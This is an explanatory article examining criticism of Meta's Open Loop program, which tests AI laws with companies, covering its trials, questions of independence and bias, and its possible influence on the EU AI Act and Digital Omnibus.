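# Criticism of Open Loop and industry-led AI policy experimentation

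## What is Open Loop, and what are its critics objecting to?

Open Loop is a program, run and funded by Meta, that tests AI laws and guidelines with companies that would have to follow them, then publishes recommendations for lawmakers. Governments and regulators often join as partners or observers. Since 2020, Open Loop has run trials in Europe, Asia and the Americas. The largest concerned the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Objections to Open Loop start from the fact that Meta builds AI systems itself and so has a stake in many of the rules it tests.

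Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later that year, announced Open Loop on January 11, 2021. In Meta's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021), Norberto Andrade, the company's global policy lead for digital and AI ethics, presented it as a consortium that would connect policymakers with technology companies and test new approaches to law before legislators enacted them. The program had already begun a trial in Singapore, in April 2020, and run one in Europe that autumn. Meta's description of the program has stayed much the same since, except that an archived copy of Open Loop's website refers to testing "new or existing" policies, laws and voluntary frameworks, rather than only new ones.

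The method, called policy prototyping, is to try out a draft or existing rule with a small group of those who would have to follow it, then revise the rule or recommend changes. The idea comes from product design, where a team builds a cheap early version, gives it to users and learns from what goes wrong. In *AI Impact Assessment*, the report on the first European trial, Andrade and Kontschieder (2021) argue that legislators debate laws at length but seldom test them, so laws often take effect before anyone knows whether they will work.

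In a public consultation, a public authority publishes its plans and anyone may comment, usually without having tried to comply with them. Consultations allow broad input, as von Knebel notes in a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila. In a prototype, the comments come from a narrower group of people who have tried to do what the text requires.

Policy prototyping also differs from a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under relaxed or guided rules and a public authority supervises. Policy prototyping tests the rules themselves, and whoever organizes the exercise is in charge. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, has a sandbox for AI, which the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) lists with a current focus on algorithmic transparency and compliance with data protection law. The ANPD also followed Open Loop's Brazilian trial, but only as an observer. Public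 supervision does not guarantee fairness, though, and von Knebel warns that sandboxes risk preferential treatment.

Andrade's launch post described four steps. The consortium first writes a policy prototype on a subject such as AI risk. Companies then apply the prototype to their own products and answer questions about how clear, applicable and effective it is. The consortium uses their answers to revise the prototype, then sends recommendations to policymakers. Facebook counted itself among the technology companies in the consortium, so a single company could take part in all four steps.

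### The first European trial

The trial that ran from September to November 2020 shows how this works. In a White Paper earlier that year, the European Commission had proposed treating an AI application as high-risk if it belonged to a listed sector and its use there was likely to create significant risks. Regulators or outside auditors would have to check such systems before deployment. Facebook replied that this could overburden developers. It suggested that companies assess the risks themselves, much as they already do for personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and called this procedure an automated decision impact assessment, or ADIA. Facebook then brought in the consulting firm Considerati and ten companies to turn the suggestion into a draft law and test it.

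Under Article 4 of that prototype law, an organization had to assess the risks of an automated decision-making system before deploying it. If the system was likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the organization had to carry out a full ADIA. One was always required if the system could discriminate, could cause the people affected to lose control, or would be used on a large scale. The ADIA had to describe the system, examine the quality of its training data, assess the risks and set out measures against them. The organization had to consult the supervisory authority before going ahead only if a high risk remained that the organization could not or would not reduce.

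Ten young companies took part, each with its own product. Feedzai chose its software for spotting fraud in applications for bank accounts, and RiAtlas chose a tool that classifies patients' state of health. The test lasted four weeks. In the first week the companies read the law and answered questions about its terms, in the second they simulated an assessment, and in the third they commented on the experience. In the fourth they received a "playbook", a guide with a step-by-step method, a list of values, a taxonomy of harms and examples of countermeasures. They submitted their answers through a smartphone app. Two of the ten, Unbabel and the face-swapping company Reface, took part only in the first week, so at most eight did the assessment.

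Every company could name some risks, but most of these were technical, such as bias in the training data. The companies identified harm to society or to a person's autonomy much less often. Most did not rate how serious a risk was, and only half felt confident that they could comply using the legal text alone. The playbook helped a good deal. After reading it, all the companies said they would change their assessments. Evo, which sells pricing software, realized only then that its product might affect shoppers' freedom of choice. The most common estimate of the work required was 5 to 50 hours, and Andrade and Kontschieder found no sign that the duty would overburden the companies.

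They then proposed a revised Article 4 that would also require companies to determine how significant each risk is, explain why their countermeasures are adequate, and assess whether deploying the system is legitimate and necessary. These added duties count against any assumption that a trial with companies can only weaken a rule.

The recommendations to lawmakers are harder to defend. One of them, to publish detailed guidance together with the law, has decent support because the companies worked first without the playbook and then with it, though the evidence is mostly their own account of the difference. But Andrade and Kontschieder also advised lawmakers to "focus on procedure instead of prescription", meaning that companies should work out the level of risk by a set method instead of the law fixing it in advance by sector. Facebook held that position before the trial began, and the trial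 could not test it, since no company tried the Commission's approach for comparison. Some of the findings even support the opposite view. If companies that assess themselves tend to overlook social harms and skip the question of severity, a legislator might reasonably conclude that the law ought to name the high-risk uses.

Andrade and Kontschieder acknowledge that the group was small and consisted of startups, that time was short, and that nobody enforced the rules. They also judge that the prototype law alone was "only partly successful" in reaching its goal. Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*, the summary on an archived copy of the program's website, omits that reservation and says the trial "demonstrated the effectiveness" of such assessments.

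### The other programs

The rule in the ADIA trial was Facebook's own idea, but the starting point varied in other trials. The Singapore trial drew on a governance framework that the state already had, according to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping*. In Mexico, the partners developed a new framework and playbook on how companies should explain their AI systems, as Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability* describes. The twin trials in Brazil and Uruguay concerned a playbook for choosing privacy-enhancing technologies, which help an organization use data without revealing whose data it is. For India, Open Loop's *Responsible AI Principles through Stakeholder Engagement* describes a framework for involving stakeholders at every stage of an AI system's life.

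Three Open Loop programs examined official texts. Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act* covers the trial of the Commission's 2021 draft AI Act. Andrade and Zarra (2022) wrote up the first part of that trial, also under the title *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Meta's *Testing the EU’s AI Act’s Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (2023) announced six recommendations for making the law clearer, more feasible and more effective. The American program, covered in Open Loop's *Generative AI Risk Management*, tested voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The British program examined the AI principles of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

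The 2025 workshops in the EU moved furthest from the original method. More than 120 business leaders, lawyers, developers and governance experts met in six cities to identify problems with EU digital law and suggest reforms, with no draft rule to apply to a product. The workshops preceded the Digital Omnibus, the package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend EU digital laws, including the AI Act and data protection law.

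| Place | Dates | Rule or guidance | Partners and observers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | April 2020 – March 2021 | Guidance on AI transparency and explainability, from the Model AI Governance Framework | Infocomm Media Development Authority; Personal Data Protection Commission | 12 companies |
| Mexico | February – August 2021 | New framework on AI transparency and explainability | C Minds; Inter-American Development Bank; support from the data protection institute INAI | 10 companies |
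| EU | 2022 – 2023 | Draft AI Act | Government of Estonia; Malta Digital Innovation Authority | Over 60 people from more than 50 companies |
| Brazil | September 2022 – April 2023 | Playbook on privacy-enhancing technologies | Instituto Liberdade Digital; ANPD and the national AI strategy's secretariat as observers | 9 organizations |
| Uruguay | September 2022 – April 2023 | The same playbook | C Minds; the digital government agency AGESIC; the data protection authority URCDP | 10 organizations |
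| India | January – August 2023 | Framework for stakeholder engagement | The Dialogue; ArtEZ University of the Arts | 12 companies |
| US | From November 2023 | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile | Accenture | 40 companies in the first phase |
| UK | From September 2024 | The CMA's AI principles | None named | UK businesses and experts |
| EU workshops | June – September 2025 | AI Act, GDPR and ePrivacy Directive | None named | Over 120 experts |

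A second Indian program, on anonymizing data under India's new data protection act, started in July 2025, and Open Loop planned to publish its report in early 2026. Open Loop's website is not always reliable on dates. On an archived copy of its homepage, Open Loop dates the launch of the AI Act program to September 2020, seven months before the Commission proposed the law. The first part of that program ran in June and July 2022.

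### The objections

Arguments about programs like Open Loop often involve two terms, regulatory capture and co-regulation. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues accept that industry participation is an important part of policymaking but warn that it can also lead to capture. In co-regulation, public authorities and industry share the work of writing or applying rules. Andrade and Kontschieder favor it for guidance such as the playbook because, they say, it adapts more easily when technology changes. A workshop where companies and officials revise a draft together could be co-regulation or a step toward capture, and telling which requires knowing who controlled it.

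English-language searches of the web, the news and academic preprints found no criticism that names Open Loop. Those searches did not specifically cover critics in Latin America or India, where Open Loop has run five programs, so they may have missed a local debate. The texts that do name the program come largely from Meta and from participants. Keepler (2021), a Spanish software company in the ADIA trial, announced its participation in terms very close to Facebook's, and the launch post includes praise from six of the other companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *CPDP LatAm 2024*, an outside source, mentions the program neutrally and confirms that the ANPD was an observer in Brazil.

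The criticism that exists is of the industry at large. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory accuses US technology companies of weakening the AI Act through direct pressure, covert groups and industry-funded experts. The charge of secrecy does not fit Open Loop very well, because Meta puts its name on the program, but the point about funding fits better. In *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights*, LobbyControl compares the Digital Omnibus with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations. Birhane, Angius and colleagues write about interference by the AI industry in general in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*.

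This wider criticism leads to four objections to Open Loop. The first is that Meta sets the agenda, because it chooses which rules to examine and helps write the questions. The second is that Meta picks the participants, so the answers come from companies it has invited. The third is that the reports are not independent, because the company behind the trial also helps write up the results (Andrade, a co-author of the ADIA report, was Facebook's policy lead). The fourth is that the work serves lobbying, because it lets Meta present its policy positions to lawmakers as the findings of an experiment. Open Loop has been fairly frank about its ambitions on this last point, promising American participants, among other benefits, the chance to "influence future approaches to (international) AI policy".

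## Who sets the questions, chooses the participants and writes the reports?

The objection that Meta sets the agenda is strongest in the UK, where Open Loop examined a market in which Meta competes: foundation models, the large, general AI systems that other companies adapt for their own products. In April 2024 the CMA, which enforces competition law in Britain, published six final principles for this market, on access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. According to *The UK CMA's AI foundation models initial report*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the CMA counted Meta among the established technology companies that had released such models, along with Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Meta's models were open, so others could download and adapt them, while rivals such as OpenAI mostly sold access to closed ones.

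Meta designed the UK program and ran it with Accenture, a consulting firm. They surveyed and interviewed 14 organizations in September and October 2024, consulted a group of outside experts, and brought both groups together with CMA officials at a workshop in London. Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) reports the results and makes eight recommendations to the CMA. Most are uncontroversial, such as a glossary and more publicity for the principles, which fewer than half of the participants had known about. But Open Loop also advised the CMA to encourage the use of open models and to speed up its reviews of partnerships, and both of these recommendations bear on Meta's own business. It also suggested to the government that future AI legislation should support open models.

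The evidence on open models is thin. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated open models higher than closed ones on transparency (4.4 against 3.2) and ease of development (4.1 against 3.6), and almost the same on security and privacy (4.3 against 4.2). They also found open models somewhat harder to staff and integrate. But only one of the 14 respondents (7%) had any experience with fully open models. That figure may understate their knowledge of open models, because the survey had a separate category for downloadable models, which probably included Meta's own. The CMA can learn from these ratings what a few organizations think of open models, but not whether wider use of them would make the market more competitive.

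Open Loop gave even less evidence for its advice on partnerships. The CMA worries that powerful partnerships could reduce other companies' ability to compete, and it repeats this concern under several of its principles. Open Loop argued that quicker reviews would benefit small companies, because a larger partner can help them develop specialized products. That may be right, but quicker reviews would also benefit large companies that want to make deals. The chapter on partnerships gives no example of a participant that was delayed by a review.

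Open Loop records a "strong sentiment" among participants that companies would need both more specific guidance and enforcement to act on the principles, especially on transparency and interoperability, though many also worried about compliance costs for smaller companies. In its eight recommendations, Open Loop never asks the CMA to enforce anything. The closest it comes is asking for guidance on how the CMA will use the principles alongside its existing powers, which participants apparently also saw as useful.

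In Meta's defense, the CMA's principles already stated that open-source models can help reduce barriers to entry, so Meta was not asking the CMA to change its position. In March 2025, a month after the report, *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025) presented British law as supporting both open and closed models. Hayter was the CMA's executive director for digital markets. Meta was also open about its role in the program, and its director of public policy for Northern Europe wrote a foreword. But the section on limitations covers only the small sample, the self-reported answers and the short period, and omits Meta's stake in the market. In July 2025, when Meta (2025) announced its backing for a $1 million program to build AI tools for British public services, it praised open models for freeing the government from contracts with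 closed providers. Knowing that Meta had a commercial reason to make the recommendation would have helped readers of the Open Loop report weigh it.

Open Loop's general method leans the same way. Open Loop's *How we work* describes a first step in which the organizers identify the regulator's goal and the requirements that "look unclear, technically unfeasible and costly". That step doesn't direct them to look for requirements that are too weak. The later tests are broader, covering whether a rule meets its goals and how it affects different groups, and the ADIA trial did end with a proposal for extra duties. Still, starting with a list of burdensome requirements probably makes the organizers more likely to find burdens.

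None of Open Loop's programs has focused mainly on social media feeds or targeted advertising, though both are central to Meta's business. One of the three laws covered in the 2025 workshops, the ePrivacy Directive, does apply to online tracking. There is some evidence of a similar pattern in academic research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of 295 papers from leading journals had ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This is what one would expect if companies steer attention away from their own products, but the study does not concern Open Loop and cannot show that industry money caused the difference.

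### The participants

Andrade and Zarra disclose how they found participants for the 2022 trial of the draft AI Act. Companies had to be active in the EU market and develop AI products that could fall under the law. Most joined after a personal invitation, though Open Loop also accepted companies that applied through its website or social media. The trial involved 62 people from 53 companies, of which 4 were large, 7 were medium-sized, 26 were small and 16 had fewer than ten employees. Over three weeks, the participants wrote 2,966 posts on a closed online forum, about 48 per person, including answers to multiple-choice questions.

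In return, the companies could attend talks and question sessions with Meta's AI researchers and with the team behind PyTorch, its open-source software for building AI models. Open Loop also featured them on its website and offered advertising credits on Meta's platforms to selected companies in the second phase. These rewards probably affect who accepts the invitation more than what participants say, since a startup seems unlikely to misreport its views on data quality for ad credits. A company that advertises on Facebook, or hopes to work with Meta, has more reason to spend three weeks on Meta's forum than one that wants to avoid Meta.

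At least five of the companies Meta gathered stood to gain from a demanding law, because they sold AI governance products, which help other companies comply with rules like the AI Act. One of them, Credo AI, wanted the law to be much more specific about which risks companies must assess. About half of the participants had little or no experience of complying with digital regulation, and some had not read the draft before they joined. These participants were well suited to showing whether a newcomer could understand the text, but less suited to estimating what compliance would involve.

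Academics, regulators, members of the European Parliament and civil society groups followed the program as partners or observers, among them Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. But the answers came almost entirely from companies, though the list of participants also includes a Lithuanian university. Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that, because these companies would probably be subject to the law, "there may be a certain bias in the answers given". They cite a 2021 paper on policy prototyping by Gils, Vranckaert and Benichou but do not discuss which way the bias might run. They also warn that the findings may not hold for medium-sized and large companies.

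Two other endnotes contain reasons for caution about one of the main results. The draft AI Act divided most duties between "providers", who develop AI systems, and "users", the organizations that use them, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. Only one of 49 respondents identified itself solely as a user, which Andrade and Zarra attribute to their decision to recruit AI companies. They also did not check whether each participant had chosen the correct role.

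Open Loop asked whether there is "always a clear distinction between a user and a provider", and 45% of the 48 respondents (about 22 people) disagreed. Some could explain why from their own work. LearnerShape, for instance, was a user as well as a provider because it relied on AI models that others had developed. A few real cases like this are enough to show that a legal definition needs attention, and a small, handpicked sample can supply them.

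Such a sample cannot establish how common the problem is. Most of the 48 respondents had come by invitation, and even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The word "always" makes the statement easy to reject, yet 55% did not reject it. Andrade and Zarra nevertheless write that "most participants" thought the two roles were not mutually exclusive in practice. They may have meant the written discussion, but the vote does not show a majority. More importantly, hardly any hospitals, employers or other ordinary users took part in the trial, although moving the line between the roles could give them new duties or relieve them of old ones.

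In one exercise, participants read about a hiring system that turned out to be biased against women and had to decide who was liable. One candidate was a "social technology company" that had supplied the open-source framework used to train the model. This closely resembled Meta's own position, since Meta was a social technology company with an open-source framework, PyTorch, and was offering participants access to the people who worked on it. Andrade and Zarra don't mention the resemblance when they present the scenario or when they discuss the limits of the research. Few participants held the framework's supplier responsible, but Andrade and Zarra did report doubts. Enzai Technologies asked what should happen if the supplier knew of a dangerous flaw and kept quiet, and Zupervise wanted the supplier to publish measures of bias to help developers understand the framework's limitations.

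### The authors and the data

Andrade and Zarra, who wrote the AI Act report, both worked on policy at Meta, Andrade as director of AI policy and Zarra as a program manager. The consultancy Considerati, which had also worked on the ADIA trial, and the innovation consultancy Hyve helped them. Consultants can improve a study's method, but they do not make the study independent of the company that brought them in.

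The government partners are a better safeguard. Estonian ministries and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority helped Meta design the program, and they had their own reasons to want a workable law. Under Open Loop's general method, policymakers also "vet outcomes". But Open Loop does not explain what happens if an official objects to a finding, or whether officials could change a report or block its publication.

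Open Loop's own team moderated the forum and asked the follow-up questions. Meta's *United States Regional Privacy Notice* (2024), which supplements Open Loop's privacy policy, describes how "we, Meta" collect, use and disclose personal information. The notice covers personal data about people in the US, not research results, but it is consistent with Open Loop being a program inside Meta rather than a separate institute. The AI Act report carries a Creative Commons license, so anyone may copy and adapt it if they credit the source. However, the findings are hard to check because the license covers the charts and selected quotations in the report, not the 2,966 posts behind them.

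Meta's staff would have written a different report if the company had only wanted arguments against the AI Act. Andrade and Zarra concluded that most participants found the tested provisions clear and feasible. They also asked whether a company that supplies an underlying model should meet the same requirements as the company that builds a high-risk system with it. They mentioned an alternative that would suit Meta better, leaving the builder to check the model, but did not choose between the two.

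Meta's public summary of the results in 2023 was more one-sided. It left out the overall finding and the warning about bias. It also credited the recommendations to "European businesses", although Andrade and Zarra, both Meta employees, had written that they formulated the recommendations themselves. They decided which of the companies' answers to turn into advice.

Open Loop discloses Meta's involvement, whereas many academics don't disclose their industry ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of the social media papers they sampled had industry ties that the journals required authors to disclose, but a reader could identify such ties in only 20%. Meta has been less clear about another of its initiatives, the Trust, Transparency & Control Labs (TTC Labs), which it set up in 2017 to hold workshops on privacy and design. TTC Labs publishes reports in support of Meta's products for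 children and teenagers.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found in *Working the Refs* that Meta had at times presented TTC Labs to officials as a separate organization. In 2021 Facebook told Australia's online safety commissioner that it had "co-developed" a design guide with TTC Labs, without mentioning that it had created TTC Labs. The same year it described TTC Labs to the Irish data protection regulator as an "external collaboration". Meta replied that its logo appears prominently on the TTC Labs website and in its reports. These findings are about TTC Labs, not Open Loop, but Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* lists both among the "cross-industry initiatives" that the company's privacy policy team supports. That description understates Meta's part in Open Loop, since Meta created and designed the UK program.

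Meta has given outsiders a much larger role in other research, but critics still objected to the arrangement. For studies of its platforms during the 2020 US election, it worked with outside academics, who registered their plans in advance, while an independent rapporteur observed the process. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that the two academic leads already had ties to Meta, that they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and that Meta had to approve every experimental design. The rapporteur called this "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced the amount of such content during the study period. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone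 measures the pollution. Nobody had told the reviewers and editors of the published work about the measures, so they could not take them into account.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue more broadly that a company can influence results without fraud through what they call design bias, meaning choices about the hypothesis, subjects and measurements that make a convenient answer more likely. They note, for example, that Meta's researchers accepted a fairly weak standard of statistical significance when looking for benefits to users' well-being. The election studies applied a stricter standard to possible harms, so an estimated 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform did not count as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to end collaboration with industry, which can give academics data they could not otherwise obtain. They are writing about technology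 research in general, but Open Loop's staff face the same kinds of choices when they decide which articles of a law to test, whom to invite and how to word a statement.

The AI Act trial had weaker formal protection than the election studies, since both of its named authors worked for Meta and the outside academics were partners or observers. But its findings were easier to check independently. The election researchers depended on data that only Meta held, whereas Open Loop asked companies for their opinions of a public legal text and published many of its questions. A university that distrusted the answers could put those questions to other companies, and to hospitals and employers, without Meta's permission.

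## Has Open Loop changed EU law?

On an archived copy of its website, Open Loop says that many of the key recommendations from its trial of the draft AI Act "were incorporated" into the final law of 2024. It lists clearer definitions, guidance on how to comply, duties that vary with the level of risk, and regulatory sandboxes. It doesn't name the articles that changed or any lawmaker who used its findings.

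Two of these areas, stricter rules for riskier systems and sandboxes, were already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Open Loop could ask companies about sandboxes because Article 53 of that draft provided for them. Lawmakers later changed the details of both, perhaps with some help from Open Loop.

Definitions and guidance need a closer look, so the table takes four of the nine recommendations that Andrade and Zarra made in November 2022 and compares them with the law before and after that date.

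| Recommendation | 2021 proposal | Final Act (2024) | Who else had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the list of roles in Article 3, or describe better how companies interact | Mainly "providers" and "users" | "Users" became "deployers"; no category for joint providers; Article 25 adds duties for suppliers of components | Parliament's legal affairs committee |
| Revise "error free" and "complete" in Article 10 | Data must be free of errors and complete | Data must be so "to the best extent possible" | Parliament, in wording that Open Loop showed to participants |
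| Provide guidance and templates for technical documentation (Article 11) | A detailed list of contents, with no template | A similar list, plus a simplified form for small companies | Unclear |
| Provide guidance on assessing risk, especially for small firms (Article 9) | National authorities advise small companies on the law | The Commission must also publish guidelines that pay attention to small companies | The Commission's own draft went part of the way |

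Lawmakers changed companies' roles less than Open Loop wanted. Andrade and Zarra suggested defining when a provider and a user who build a system together become "co-providers". The final Act calls users "deployers" but has no co-provider category. But Article 25 comes fairly close to meeting the request for a clearer account of how companies interact. It requires most companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical help they will give.

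But Andrade and Zarra themselves credit Parliament's legal affairs committee with addressing part of the problem in August 2022, before their report came out. They also overlooked Article 28 of the original draft, which the trial did not cover. Some participants pointed out that a hospital might no longer be just a user if it altered the AI system it had bought. Article 28 already made a user the provider if it changed a high-risk system's purpose or substantially modified the system.

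The final text on data is much closer to what Open Loop recommended, but Parliament had already proposed similar wording. Participants thought it unrealistic to require data that was complete and free of errors, and the Italian-British company Evo said no such data set exists. Open Loop then showed them Parliament's alternative, which required data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" and as complete as possible. Some saw a slight improvement, while others found the new wording too vague to measure. Andrade and Zarra report that participants on the whole considered it an improvement that still fell short.

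The final Act uses nearly the same words as Parliament's version. Open Loop may have given negotiators a reason to keep a change they had already drafted, which can matter when Parliament still has to negotiate a text with national governments. But Open Loop did not originate the change, and it cites no negotiator who relied on its evidence.

If Open Loop influenced the Act, it most likely did so on technical documentation. Only half of the 40 respondents said they understood how much detail they had to give about how they developed their systems, and the companies wanted guidance, templates and metrics. The final Act lets small companies provide simplified documentation and requires the Commission to produce a form for them. Open Loop may have contributed to this, although a template is an obvious request, and Open Loop wanted one for everybody. Andrade and Zarra also asked for enough qualified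 officials to read the documents, but the 2021 draft already required governments to provide such officials.

One overlap between the trial and the final Act goes against Meta's interests. Participants who built on another company's pre-trained model said they could not describe its training data, because only the original developer had that information. The VR Hive, a British company, expected it to be "extremely difficult" to work out who should prepare the documentation. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that others adapt, to give information to the companies that build on them, with an exception for some open-source models.

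Andrade and Zarra had raised this idea without recommending it. In 2025, Meta asked the Commission to delete the whole chapter that contains this duty. The companies in Meta's trial described a real problem, but they probably weren't why the EU legislated on it. National governments had been discussing general-purpose AI since November 2021, more than six months before the trial.

### Access to lawmakers

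Open Loop reached people who were writing the law, an audience that a startup with complaints about Article 10 would have struggled to get alone. Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, gave the opening keynote at the trial's kickoff event, which more than 80 people attended. Andrade and Zarra also thank Eva Maydell, who handled the Act for Parliament's industry committee, among the program's partners and observers.

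Tudorache's keynote doesn't show that he agreed with the host, however. In March 2023, he and his fellow negotiator Brando Benifei proposed treating systems like ChatGPT, which can write complex texts without human oversight, as high-risk. According to *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory's late 2023 report on the final negotiations, this was much stricter than the large technology companies wanted. Parliament later settled on lighter duties. *Byte by byte* attributes the change to lobbying by these companies and doesn't mention Open Loop.

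The panel at the kickoff event included Horst Heitz, who chaired the steering board of SME Connect, a network for small and medium-sized businesses whose backers include Meta. Andrade and Zarra give his title in their acknowledgments but don't mention the connection to Meta. In 2022, three members of the European Parliament, Christel Schaldemose, René Repasi and Paul Tang, complained to Parliament's president that SME Connect, Allied for Startups and other organizations funded by large technology companies were using "covert misleading ways" to influence policymakers. The complaint concerned the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not the AI Act or Open Loop.

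Corporate Europe Observatory printed replies defending both groups in its February 2023 report. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP who worked on the AI Act, said SME Connect only brings companies together to talk, takes no position and sends MEPs no written input. He acknowledged that some large technology companies belong to its "Friends of SMEs" network. Allied for Startups, which Meta also sponsors, said it consults its member associations on all its positions. Parliament had not publicly followed up on the complaint by the time the report came out.

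Open Loop was publicly Meta's program, but a panelist from SME Connect could still have led the audience to think that small businesses were speaking independently of Meta. Small businesses' interests sometimes differ from those of large technology companies. When the software association BSA circulated a letter against regulating general-purpose AI, the European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because exempting large developers would shift the work of compliance onto smaller firms. BSA replied that including them would burden developers of every size.

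### Meta's direct lobbying

Meta also used conventional lobbying on the AI Act. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 10 with Meta, 28 with Google and 18 with BEUC, a European consumer organization. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of the total. From January to autumn 2023, they accounted for 67% of meetings with MEPs (185 of 277) and 87% of the meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI (84 of 97).

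These counts are rough. Most MEPs did not have to report their meetings, and neither did their assistants, who do much of the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory found meetings with MEPs by searching meeting descriptions for references to AI, so it may have included some that had little to do with the AI Act and missed others with vague titles. The figures are decent evidence that industry had more access than civil society, but they don't show whether either group changed anyone's position.

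During the final negotiations, Meta sent national governments a 134-page document with four columns. Three gave the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council, where the governments negotiate. The fourth gave "Meta's suggestion", with new wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles. Andrade and Zarra's recommendations, by contrast, fill about a page and include no finished legal text.

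If Meta changed the AI Act, it more likely did so through its 134 pages of amendments than through Open Loop. The Open Loop trial could have made the amendments more credible, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not report that they drew on it. Meta also lost its main argument, because the final Act regulates general-purpose models.

### The 2025 workshops

The 2025 workshops had no draft rule to test, so they looked more like lobbying than the earlier trials did. More than 120 people met in six cities, including Brussels, Paris and Warsaw, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This probably made companies franker about the regulators who supervise them. But readers of the results cannot tell whether a demand came from a Danish startup, a law firm or Meta itself, or how many participants agreed with it.

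Open Loop summarized the results as a "Regulatory Iceberg" with three layers: conflicting laws, fragmented institutions and a regulatory culture that holds back innovation. It described the Digital Omnibus and similar efforts as necessary but insufficient, and called for a "paradigm shift" away from what it considered a "zero-risk" approach to enforcement.

Meta was using much the same language. In a submission to the Commission on October 14, a few weeks after the last workshop, Meta (2025) called the Omnibus "an encouraging first step" and complained of a "zero-risk mentality" in data protection. In March 2026, Meta (2026) told the Commission that a wider review of EU digital law had to deliver a "paradigm shift". This is unsurprising, since Meta runs Open Loop. The participants may have influenced Meta's views, but Meta needed little persuading.

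Meta's own demands, however, were much more specific. It wanted the EU to pause the AI Act, delete the rules on general-purpose models, allow more use of cookies without consent, and delay a rule on removable batteries that would affect its AI glasses. None of these demands appears in Open Loop's summary of the workshops. Meta did not mention the workshops in its October submission either, which would be odd if it had held them mainly to collect evidence for its lobbying.

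Many others were also calling for simpler rules. CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wrote in October that the EU should "fundamentally restructure" its rulebook instead of adjusting procedures in a few laws. The European Commission (2025) had run its own "reality checks", in which it asked businesses how digital rules affected their daily work. In September, *Making the EU's digital regulatory reset count*, from the think tank Centre for European Reform (2025), had praised the Commission for starting to address the complexity.

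Many of these complaints echo a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, former president of the European Central Bank, whom Meta cites in the opening lines of its submission. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that Draghi criticized uneven enforcement of the GDPR across member states. It also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who doubts that regulation explains Europe's weakness in technology, since Europe had very little tech regulation when companies like Google and Meta were founded.

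Open Loop comments in its report on the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission published on November 19, so the finished report cannot have shaped that proposal. The workshops could have influenced it if Commission officials attended or heard about them, but Open Loop doesn't say in its summary whether any did.

### The Digital Omnibus

The most detailed case that industry shaped the proposal is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), which compares passages of the Omnibus with lobbying papers and finds some close matches. The AI Act required companies that judged their own systems not to be high-risk to register them in a public database. Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, asked the EU to drop this duty, and the Commission proposed dropping it. Google and a second trade association wanted more freedom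 to process sensitive personal data in order to detect bias in AI systems, and the Commission proposed that too. In the section on delays to the AI Act, the two groups quote Meta's call for a pause, but they do not mention Open Loop.

Other matches are weaker. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse data requests from people who abuse their right to access their own data. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl trace this to Google, but the Google wording they quote is about requests that would take disproportionate effort rather than abusive ones. The German government had also lobbied for the change. The two groups think insurance companies were decisive on automated decisions.

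Their analysis covers the Commission's proposal, not the law that followed. The amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against reading them as a broad pause. The amendments moved the deadline for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, from August 2026 to December 2027. AI in products like toys and medical devices has until August 2028. The EU also banned AI systems designed to generate intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material.

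Meta got part of what it wanted. It had asked for a pause of the whole Act and got a delay for high-risk systems, while the rules on general-purpose models stayed in force. It had also asked for fewer regulators, and the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI built into very large online platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. But the AI Office can also carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, powers a company is unlikely to lobby for. Google did better on bias detection, since Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for it among the changes. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the July law is only the AI strand of the package. The proposals on data protection and cookies belong to a different part.

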